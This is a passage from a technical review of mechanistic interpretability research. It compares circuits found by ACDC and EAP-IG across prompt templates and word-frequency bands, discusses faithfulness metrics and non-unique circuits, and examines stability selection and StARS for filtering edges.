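They applied it to 3,000 prompts for the name task, with 15 wordings, two orders of the names and 100 prompts for each combination. They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard index. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. One group came from prompts like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer was the first name. The other came from prompts like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer was the second name. Within each group, the 15 wordings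 made no clear difference.

Pythia-160M showed nearly the opposite pattern, with many small clusters that followed the wording and little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B leaned towards a split by name order, but its clusters didn't match either division well. How similar two prompts look to a human is therefore a poor guide to whether a model processes them with the same circuit.

Franco and colleagues also compared the two groups in GPT-2 small. In both, head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 attends to the name because of this mark. When the answer is the first name, head 9 can't use this mark and relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The descriptions are only suggestive. In GPT-2 small,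 63% of the signals had descriptions that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than they fitted random text.

A small change of wording can add a step to a circuit. A sentence with "were commuting to the station" contains two instances of "to", one before "the station" and one before the missing name. In Pythia-160M, one head then performs an extra step that seems to mark the second "to" as the one that introduces a recipient. This step is absent with "were working at the store", where the sentence has only one "to". The two circuits are otherwise very similar.

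Attribution graphs also study single prompts, but their nodes are features of a learned replacement model, so they can be wrong where that model differs from the original. Franco and colleagues trace the original model directly. *Query Circuits* (2025) studies one question but combines EAP-IG results over several paraphrases of it. A graph of a single prompt cannot blend different mechanisms from different prompts, but a researcher needs many such graphs to learn how far any one of them generalises.

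### The same nodes with different edges

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the hand-mapped name circuit in GPT-2 small on altered prompts, and its results seem at first to contradict those above. In the original prompts, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once, so a model can find the answer by discarding the repeated name. Some of the altered prompts repeat the recipient's name too, so this rule no longer singles out one name. GPT-2 small does worse on these prompts but doesn't fail completely, and it still uses the known circuit's nodes.

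Nodes can stay the same while the edges between them change. The head that copies the name in GPT-2 small is in the circuit for both name orders, but it receives different signals in each. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by nodes, then by edges, and then by edges and signals together, and the templates separated more clearly at each step. They also found that prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used mostly the same components in mGPT, a multilingual model, but circuits for the same name order still grouped by language once the comparison included signals.

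Circuits are also more likely to share nodes than edges by chance. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contained a random half of them would have a node Jaccard index of about 1/3, which would be remarkably high for edges. The nodes can therefore generalise even if the edges depend on the template, and saying that the nodes generalise is a weaker claim about how the model works.

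### Using a circuit on another template

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were and found that different edges do not necessarily mean different computations. To test whether rewording changes the computation, one can take the circuit found with one wording and measure its faithfulness on another.

Rai and colleagues did this for 32 variants of four tasks, including the name task. The variants differ in syntax, subject matter or complexity (for example, three people in the sentence instead of two), so some change more than the wording. For each variant, they averaged edge scores over 600 prompts and tested the circuit on 200 others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

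| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The table counts pairs of variants across three models. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In the name task, 18 of 21 pairs failed in at least one direction. None of the repeated-sequence pairs failed, so changing the surface form of a prompt doesn't always matter.

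If the harder variant of a task needs everything the easier one needs and something more, its circuit should work on the easier variant, but not vice versa. Partial overlap between two distinct mechanisms could also produce this one-way transfer. The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model handles variants of one task differently.

Wu and colleagues give an extreme example of failed transfer. In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" each have more than 700 edges, but their Jaccard index is only 0.13. That is well above the chance level of 0.01, but no higher than the overlaps Hanna and colleagues often found between circuits for different tasks in the same model. On the "teachers" prompt, the correct verb form leads by 0.12 in probability in the full model and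 by 0.07 in the prompt's own circuit. With the "senators" circuit, the wrong form leads by 0.22. The "teachers" circuit did less damage on the "senators" prompt, where the correct form led by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. Wu and colleagues present this pair to show that such a reversal can happen, and it doesn't measure how common reversals are.

Reversals matter when researchers try to control a model by strengthening or suppressing a circuit, because the intervention could have the wrong effect on an untested template. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates to judge how far to trust an intervention. The results of Rai and colleagues give limited support for this. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for those that transferred in both. Overlap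 may give some warning of complete failure, but it didn't distinguish full transfer from one-way transfer, so testing the circuit directly on new templates is safer.

Wu and colleagues also connect shared circuits to how well models generalise. A person can solve all the prompts of a task with one procedure, so they think a model that needs a separate procedure for each template has compressed its training data poorly and is less intelligent. If they are right, a model with one circuit for all templates should handle an unfamiliar template better. The argument is plausible for the name task, where the templates call for the same steps, but weaker for agreement, where a model that can read the number off the last word doesn't need to search the rest of the sentence. Their experiments compare circuits and don't test whether models whose circuits are more similar across templates generalise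 better.

### The high overlap under paraphrase

The overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing is partly due to their choice of tasks. They did not paraphrase the prompts for agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues describe two groups with almost no shared edges in GPT-2 small. On the name task, the result depends on what a paraphrase changes. If it keeps the order of the names, the experiments of Franco and colleagues suggest that the circuit in GPT-2 small should hardly change. The same paraphrases might have had a larger effect in Pythia-160M, which Méloux and colleagues did not test.

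They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each paraphrased dataset contains a similar mix of sentence patterns, the averages should be similar too, as with the two researchers whose datasets were both 90% template A. Wu and colleagues compared individual prompts from different templates, so averaging could not hide the differences.

Circuit size probably adds to the contrast. The circuits of Méloux and colleagues are small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, their standard settings gave 16 edges for greater-than and 7 for the name task. In a dataset with ten equally common templates, an edge that scores 1.0 on one template and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every template. A small averaged circuit therefore tends to consist of edges that all the templates share. The agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues compared have hundreds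 of edges, so they can include more edges specific to one template.

The circuits of Rai and colleagues fall in between, because each is averaged over many prompts of a single variant. Their median overlaps of about 0.5 suggest that averaging alone doesn't guarantee an index near 0.8 when each variant is averaged separately. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and circuit sizes differ. A direct test would be to find an averaged circuit for each template at one fixed size, then compare the overlap between templates with the overlap between two halves of the same template's prompts.

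The figure of 0.799 is good evidence that the averaged circuit for a given mix of prompts can survive paraphrasing, but only weak evidence that the model uses the same edges for every wording.

### Faithfulness on individual prompts

An averaged circuit can be faithful on average and still fit many individual prompts badly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders observed that faithfulness varies widely from prompt to prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who showed that the name circuit can fail systematically on ordinary prompts that nobody designed to break it.

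Wu and colleagues reply to the observation by Miller and colleagues that most of the extreme scores come from the way researchers calculate faithfulness. Write $Q_{\text{model}}$ for the change in the full model's output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ for the circuit's change. Unfaithfulness is the distance of their ratio from 1:

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|.$$

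If the full model barely reacts to the difference between the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny error can produce a huge score. Here are two invented prompts:

| Prompt | Model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Weak effect | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 5 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is more than twelve times as high.

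Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Extreme unfaithfulness usually occurred on prompts where the full model's change was near zero, and the gap itself tended to be smaller on those prompts. The scores varied just as widely when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts wasn't the main cause. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and around 80 in a larger circuit, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model.

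They found a second reason why prompts with weak effects score badly. On prompts with a strong effect, the most important edges have much higher scores, while the many minor edges score about the same as on other prompts. Suppose the scores of a circuit's edges add up to 0.9 on a strong prompt and 0.1 on a weak one, while those of the excluded edges add up to 0.1 on both. The circuit then accounts for 90% of the total score on the strong prompt but only half on the weak one.

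They address this by adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. In the table, the circuit's changes sum to 0.36 and the model's to 0.51, so the unfaithfulness is 0.29, compared with 2.7 when the two separate scores are averaged. This keeps prompts with weak effects from dominating the result, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's output changes by 0.5 on each of two templates and the circuit's changes by 0.7 on one and 0.3 on the other, the combined score is perfect although the circuit is wrong on both. Researchers can catch this by reporting the gap between the circuit and the model separately for each template.

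On the "teachers" prompt, the circuit from the other prompt moved the verb's lead from 0.12 to −0.22. These figures are plain probabilities, so division by a small number cannot explain the reversal. It may not explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found either, since Wu and colleagues did not examine those. Comparing the raw outputs of the circuit and the full model on the failing prompts would show whether the circuit is missing something.

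## The same task with rarer or more common words

Rewording a prompt can change the task itself, for instance by moving the noun that determines the verb. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prompt pattern fixed and varying only how common the words were. They found different circuits for rare and common words, but when they tested these circuits, the differences mostly did not affect what the circuits could do. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

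### Copying words from four frequency bands

Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth that the model must copy, ten unrelated words, and the first five again. In a shorter version, "lamp river stone cloud paper lamp river", the model should predict "stone" next. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the second copy of the first five words, so there is no repeated sequence to continue.

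Earlier research traced this kind of copying to two types of attention head. A previous-token head records at each word which word came before it, so at "stone" it records "river". When the model reaches the second "river", an induction head uses that record to find "stone" and copies it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could count how often each word occurred in it. Their four frequency bands were centred on about 2.4, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

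Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, and either property could affect a circuit. The researchers therefore used only lowercase words and took the same number of words of each length from every band, which left 703 words per band. A fifth, even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately without matching lengths. Other properties that correlate with frequency, such as which words tend to occur together, could still differ between the bands.

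Each condition has three datasets, or draws, with freshly sampled words, and each model has one circuit per draw. Five models, five conditions and three draws give 75 circuits. The repeated draws show how much circuits differ when only the sample changes. The four larger models predicted the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every condition. The smallest was right only 30% of the time in the rarest of the four bands and 67% in the most common, so its results are harder to interpret.

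### How ACDC finds a circuit

Conmy and colleagues introduced the pruning algorithm ACDC in 2023. Like the pruning method for image models described earlier, it tests one edge at a time, in this case working backwards from the output. To measure the damage, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

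Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the full model gives to $w$ as the next word, and $q(w)$ is the probability that the pruned model gives it. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the full model gives the right word a probability of 90%, the pruned model gives it 60%, and both put the rest on the same other word, the divergence is 0.23.

1. Deliver the corrupted activation along the next edge, as well as along all the edges removed so far.
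2. Measure how much the divergence rises.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, and keep it otherwise.
4. Move on to the next edge.

(The formula printed in the paper compares the total divergence with $\tau$. The finished circuits have divergences more than a hundred times as large as $\tau$, so the rule must concern the rise.)

The researchers chose $\tau$ for each model on the control condition and used it for every band, so differences between bands can't come from tuning. The circuits contain from about 3% of the edges in the largest model to 31% in the smallest. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band.

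Early removals affect later ones, as in the image models. For example, two edges might carry the same information, with $\tau$ set to 0.0006. If removing the first edge raises the divergence by 0.0005 on one dataset, ACDC removes it and then has to keep the second. If removing it raises the divergence by 0.0007 on another dataset, ACDC keeps it and can remove the second. The two circuits then contain different edges because of a 0.0002 difference in divergence.

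### Overlap within and between bands

The table gives the mean Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same model.

| Model | Same band, different draws | Different bands | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
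| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

Circuits from the same band overlap more in every model, and no interval includes zero, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But the effect is much smaller than the variation between draws. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges if they come from the same band and 54% if they come from different bands. Almost half of the edges would therefore differ between a circuit found on rare words and one found on common words, but word frequency would explain little of that difference, because circuits from two samples of rare words would differ nearly as much.

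In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also contain somewhat more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits keep 3.2% of the graph for the rarest band of words and 2.5% for the most common band. This difference in size may explain part of the gap in overlap.

### Transfer of circuits and edges

A cross-condition transfer test measures how accurate a circuit found under one condition is on inputs from another. Circuits in this study were on average only 2 or 3 percentage points less accurate on other conditions than on their own. But the direction of transfer mattered in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones.

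Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. However, rare words might also need extra computation, as the harder task variants discussed earlier do. Testing whole circuits can't rule this out.

They therefore counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges found in all five, which they call the universal core, keep 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.

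Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is too strict, probably because of noise. A useful edge with an 80% chance of being in the circuit for any given condition has only a 33% chance of being in all five, but a 94% chance of being in at least three. Because the majority core of edges found in at least three conditions performs well, edges found in only one or two bands can contribute little. The universal core contains most of the known copying mechanism, including all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that show the typical induction pattern.

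The next test added a band's specific edges to the universal core and compared the gains in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

A transfer efficiency near 100% means that the added edges help on all bands, and one near 0% means that they help only on the band they came from. Transfer efficiency was 81% in the smallest model and between 93% and 97% in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

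These gains are surprisingly large. Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing beyond the shared ones. Yet in all five models, the gain on the edges' own condition equals, to two decimal places, the whole accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Most likely, the test added every edge outside the universal core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, transfer efficiency mostly measures how well whole circuits transfer, on a different scale, and is weak evidence about edges unique to one band. The result for edges found in at least three conditions doesn't depend on this.

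### Why band-specific edges rarely recur

Only 1% to 2% of band-specific edges appear in all three samples from their band, compared with 57% to 82% of universal edges. If an edge were needed only for rare words, ACDC should find it on almost every sample of rare words.

The figures look more like chance. If edges had a 10% probability of being in the circuit on any sample, whatever the band, then of those that appeared at least once in three draws, 90% would appear in only one, 10% in two and 0.4% in all three. The observed shares are 87–93%, 6–12% and about 1%.

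Ranking the edges separately by EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, also suggests that most band-specific edges are borderline. If the circuit has 1,000 edges, the median universal edge ranks between about 390th and 500th, depending on the model, while the median band-specific edge ranks between 1,100th and 3,300th. Selecting the top 1,000 edges by this ranking would therefore leave out most band-specific edges.

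Circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another draw of the same band as on their own draw. Yet in Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend majority voting, which here means keeping only the edges found in at least two of three draws. An edge with a 10% chance of appearing in each draw has a 2.8% chance of being kept, while an edge with a 90% chance of appearing has a 97% chance of being kept. The researchers report that combining draws raised accuracy by about 5 points, but they attribute the gain to majority voting in one place and to pooling all the draws' edges in another.

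Voting can fail when several routes are interchangeable. If each draw picks one of three equally good routes at random, there is a 22% chance that every route appears once and the vote discards them all. More draws would help, and the researchers recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of compute, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

### Swapping internal states between bands

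Transfer tests compare what circuits can do, but the full model might still represent rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from one band and saved its internal state at the last word after a given layer. They then inserted this state into a run on a prompt from another band and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer.

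At the best layer, the swap succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band. But the best layer was the last one in three of the five models, and by then the model has mostly worked out the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models store the answer in the same format across bands, but much weaker evidence that they find it in the same way.

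The model did reach its final answer later for rare words than for common ones. The researchers converted its internal state after each layer into a prediction and found that it reached this answer 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. They don't know why. The delay was almost the same in the extracted circuits as in the full models, so pruning did not cause it.

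### Could the tests have found a difference?

The transfer tests found a small but statistically significant advantage for a circuit's own band in every model, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that even this small advantage comes from their use of corrupted activations, because it disappeared when they replaced the excluded activations with zeros. But zeros reduced the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to almost nothing, so any advantage there would be hard to detect. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not significant, but it was still estimated at 4.8 to 6.9 points in those three models, so a modest effect of word frequency is still possible.

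EAP-IG gave similar results. Its circuits had at most a 4.6-point advantage on their own band, and the advantage changed sign between settings.

Broad transfer would be uninformative if any reasonable circuit worked on any inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were more specific to their task but varied more within that task.

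The frequency-band study addresses this worry with a positive control, a case where the researchers knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. With one cue, the model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer the query from a memorised table.

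Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying and spared the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks there had the opposite effect. ACDC then gave clearly different results for the two rules in all six:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different draws | 0.79 | almost unchanged |
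| Different rules | 0.21 | 58% |

Circuit size alone would give an index of 0.14. Each test compares the two rules' answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −6%). The methods can therefore detect two largely separate mechanisms in a small model, but they might miss a partial separation in a larger one.

The researchers also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the verb must agree with "curtains" even though the nearer noun is singular. Across three frequency bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on their own band, but the difference was significant only in Pythia-410M. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from different draws.

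On the agreement task, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common to rare words than from rare to common. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the asymmetry on the copying task. The evidence from agreement is narrower because Bayat Makou and colleagues did not swap internal states for that task.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

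All the transfer results above come from edge-level evaluation, which delivers clean activations only along the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because all of a component's outgoing edges carry clean activations if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and 2 are in the circuit, edge-level evaluation keeps only those 2 clean, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100 clean.

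Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy on the universal core, a deliberately incomplete circuit. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest (about 97% versus 12%). Full circuits in the largest model already reach 88% at edge level, so the more lenient source-level test could add at most 12 points to their accuracy.

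Source-level evaluation also makes transfer tests too easy to pass. If two circuits contain the same components but connect them differently, this evaluation can restore all the missing connections in both, so they would perform equally well even if one lacked edges needed to process the inputs.

### Several valid circuits in one network

The search for a circuit can have more than one correct answer even when sampling error plays no part. A small network for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, illustrates this. Give it four hidden neurons:

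$$h_1=\max(0,A-B),\quad h_2=\max(0,B-A),\quad h_3=\max(0,A+B-1),\quad h_4=A+B.$$

The output is $h_1+h_2+h_4-2h_3$, and a total above 0.5 counts as true.

| A | B | $h_1+h_2$ | $h_4-2h_3$ | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons are enough to compute XOR, and so are the last two. The first pair computes it as "A without B, or B without A", and the second as "at least one, but not both". These circuits share no hidden neurons. The table already contains every possible input, so more data can't resolve this non-identifiability.

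Trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

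These counts overstate the number of distinct explanations, because adding surplus neurons to a valid circuit can leave it valid. In the hand-made network, six sets of hidden neurons compute XOR, but two of them are pairs and the other four each consist of one of those pairs plus extra neurons. Méloux and colleagues also caution that their tiny networks differ greatly from language models.

Language models can also contain very different valid circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt when all other edges were set to zero.

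Chen and colleagues think the alternative circuits coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which are mostly inactive until a researcher disables the main ones. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-2 contains two subgraphs capable of the task, but it doesn't establish that the model uses both on ordinary prompts, because the search rewarded low overlap and set everything outside each subgraph to zero.

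The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an exhaustive test of subsets of selected neuron groups in pretrained models. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### What a different graph can establish

Two sets of inputs may yield different circuits because the model processes them differently. The circuits may also differ because borderline edges fell on different sides of the cutoff, or because the search found different circuits that are equally valid. So a different graph is not enough to show that the mechanism is different. In the XOR network, a search could return the first pair of neurons on one run and the second pair on another, although the network does the same thing both times.

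Circuits with the same output can have different mechanisms, as the two XOR circuits show by using different logic. So the title of the frequency-band study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is stronger than its transfer tests support. The tests do make large differences between bands unlikely, at least for whole edges in the copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also leave open whether the models have several independent pathways for copying or whether ACDC returns different parts of one redundant computation. Settling this would require disabling several circuits together.

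Low overlap between the circuits for two conditions is not enough to show that the conditions use different mechanisms. The overlap should be clearly lower than between two draws from the same condition, and at edge level, each circuit should work much better on its own condition than on the other. The two-rule control met both requirements, but the frequency bands did not meet either.

Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion to edges between whole components. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all word positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and their circuits would still transfer. In a rough check with gradients, the bands differed very slightly more than the draws in how much each position contributed, but this check does not replace finding a separate circuit at each position.

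A head or MLP block can also send different information along the same edge. For example, the head that copies the name in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on the order of the names. If Pythia's heads use different features for rare and common words, transferring a circuit preserves both sets, and the test shows no difference. Detecting it would require circuits whose nodes are features inside the components, which Bayat Makou and colleagues did not build.

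## Keeping only the edges that survive changes to the dataset

Circuits found on different samples usually share some edges and differ in others. One response is to run circuit discovery on many subsamples of the dataset and keep only the edges that appear often. Majority voting over a few draws, mentioned earlier, is a simple version of this. Statisticians developed more careful versions, some with guarantees, before interpretability researchers took up the idea.

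The extra runs can take little compute. EAP-IG averages its scores over prompts, so a researcher can save each prompt's scores once and average them again for every subsample. ACDC has to repeat its pruning each time. If each run used the average GPU time of the 75 circuits in the word-frequency study, 100 subsamples would take about 980 GPU-hours.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a general procedure for problems such as finding which of thousands of genes affect a measured quantity. Applied to edges, it works as follows:

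1. Draw a random half of the inputs without replacement.
2. Run the discovery method on that half.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the edges that appear in at least a share $t$ of the runs.

They report that any $t$ between 0.6 and 0.9 tends to give similar results. In one test they used 115 measurements of a bacterium's vitamin production and the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the measurements, so the shuffled genes could no longer predict vitamin production. A standard selection method, tuned in the usual way, picked 14 shuffled genes. When they chose genes by selection frequency instead, the first four were all unshuffled.

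Their main theorem limits the expected number of false selections, $V$. If there are $p$ candidate edges and a run selects $q$ of them on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}.$$

If each run selects 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and the required frequency is 0.9, the bound is 40,000 / (0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5 false edges. With 1,000 edges per run, it rises to 38.

The proof compares two halves of the data that have no inputs in common. The halves are independent, so a false edge that is selected on one half with probability at most $q/p$ is selected on both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. An edge that appears in 90% of all halves is missing from 10%, so it must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. For a general threshold $t$, this share is $2t-1$. By Markov's inequality, a false edge reaches this share in a given dataset with probability at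 most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ false edges gives the bound.

### Exchangeability and edges in a network

The probability of $q/p$ depends on two assumptions. The first is that the discovery method does no worse than random guessing, which is usually safe to assume. The second is that the false edges are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the joint probabilities of their selection, so every false edge is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is a strong assumption, but they found that the bound worked well on real data.

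Exchangeability is implausible for edges in a transformer. Some components write much larger activations than others, so their edges have noisier scores, and a rule that keeps only complete paths makes the selection of one edge depend on the selection of its neighbours. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying several discovery settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. If each circuit had contained just ten edges picked at random, about 3,100 different edges would have appeared. The comparison is rough because the circuits were not independent, but it suggests that false selections concentrate on a small group of edges.

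That concentration weakens the bound. Suppose each run selects 200 edges, of which 100 are false and always come from the same pool of 400. Each edge in the pool then has a 25% chance of being selected in each run, compared with the 0.6% that the theorem assumes. The same argument then gives a bound of 400 × 0.25² / 0.8, or about 31 false edges.

It is also unclear what counts as a false edge. In the gene problem, a false selection is a gene with no effect. Almost every edge in a network has some effect, so a researcher would have to call an edge false when its population score is below the cutoff. False edges defined this way cannot be exchangeable, because an edge just below the cutoff appears in nearly half of all runs, while a negligible edge appears in almost none.

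Shah and Samworth avoid both problems in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), which draws the subsamples as pairs of complementary halves. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that their bounds require neither exchangeability nor a method better than guessing. This is because the bounds count edges with a low selection probability instead of false edges. In the GPT-2 example, the final graph would contain on average at most 1.5 edges that have no more than a 0.6% chance of being selected on a random half-sized sample. This guarantee makes sense for circuits, but it doesn't cover an edge with a 10% chance.

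### StARS

Stability selection takes the number of edges per run as given and filters the results. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, use subsamples to decide how many edges the graph should have in the first place. If an edge appears in a share $\theta$ of the subsamples, two random subsamples disagree about it with probability

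$$\xi = 2\theta(1-\theta).$$

An edge's instability is 0 if it appears in all or none of the subsamples, 0.18 if it appears in 90% of them, and 0.5 if it appears in half. StARS starts with an empty graph, gradually relaxes the selection rule, and stops when the average instability over all possible edges reaches a limit, which is 0.05 by default.

Liu and colleagues would rather include a few false edges than miss true ones, because biologists can test a suspected link between genes later but are unlikely to rediscover an omitted one. In a simulation with 100 variables and 400 observations, StARS found 87% of the true edges, and 64% of the edges it drew were true. Choosing the density by cross-validation found every true edge, but only 14% of the edges drawn were true. Erring towards extra edges could also suit circuits, since researchers can test doubtful edges afterwards by patching.

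However, the default settings would not work for circuits. A method that picked 200 of the 32,491 possible edges at random would have an average instability of only 1.2%, because nearly all possible edges would be absent from both graphs in any pair. It could pick about 830 edges at random before reaching the 5% limit. The suggested subsample size, $10\sqrt{n}$, is also a problem for small datasets. With 100 prompts, every subsample would contain all 100, so the subsamples would be identical.

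Co-activation graphs are a better match because they are often denser. If a graph joins 7.5% of all pairs of neurons, selecting edges at random gives an average instability of 14%, so the default limit could reject an unreliable graph. In *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models*, Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz (2016) extend StARS from single edges to small subgraphs, and report that requiring both to be stable recovers graphs better. A similar requirement might help with circuits, where an edge is of little use without the rest of its path.

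No study seems to have used StARS on a neural network's graph. The closest use of stability selection is in *CIRCUS*, where Parekh (2026) varied the pruning settings but not the data. He pruned each prompt's attribution graph under several combinations of thresholds and kept the edges that survived all of them. He points out that the theorem's error control doesn't carry over, because he chose the settings by hand. An edge that survives every setting could still be absent from the graph for another prompt.

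### Filtering edges with the bootstrap

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did vary the data, computing EAP-IG scores on 10 samples. The score changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the name task, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The sign indicates whether an edge helps or hurts performance, so they tried removing edges whose sign was uncertain.

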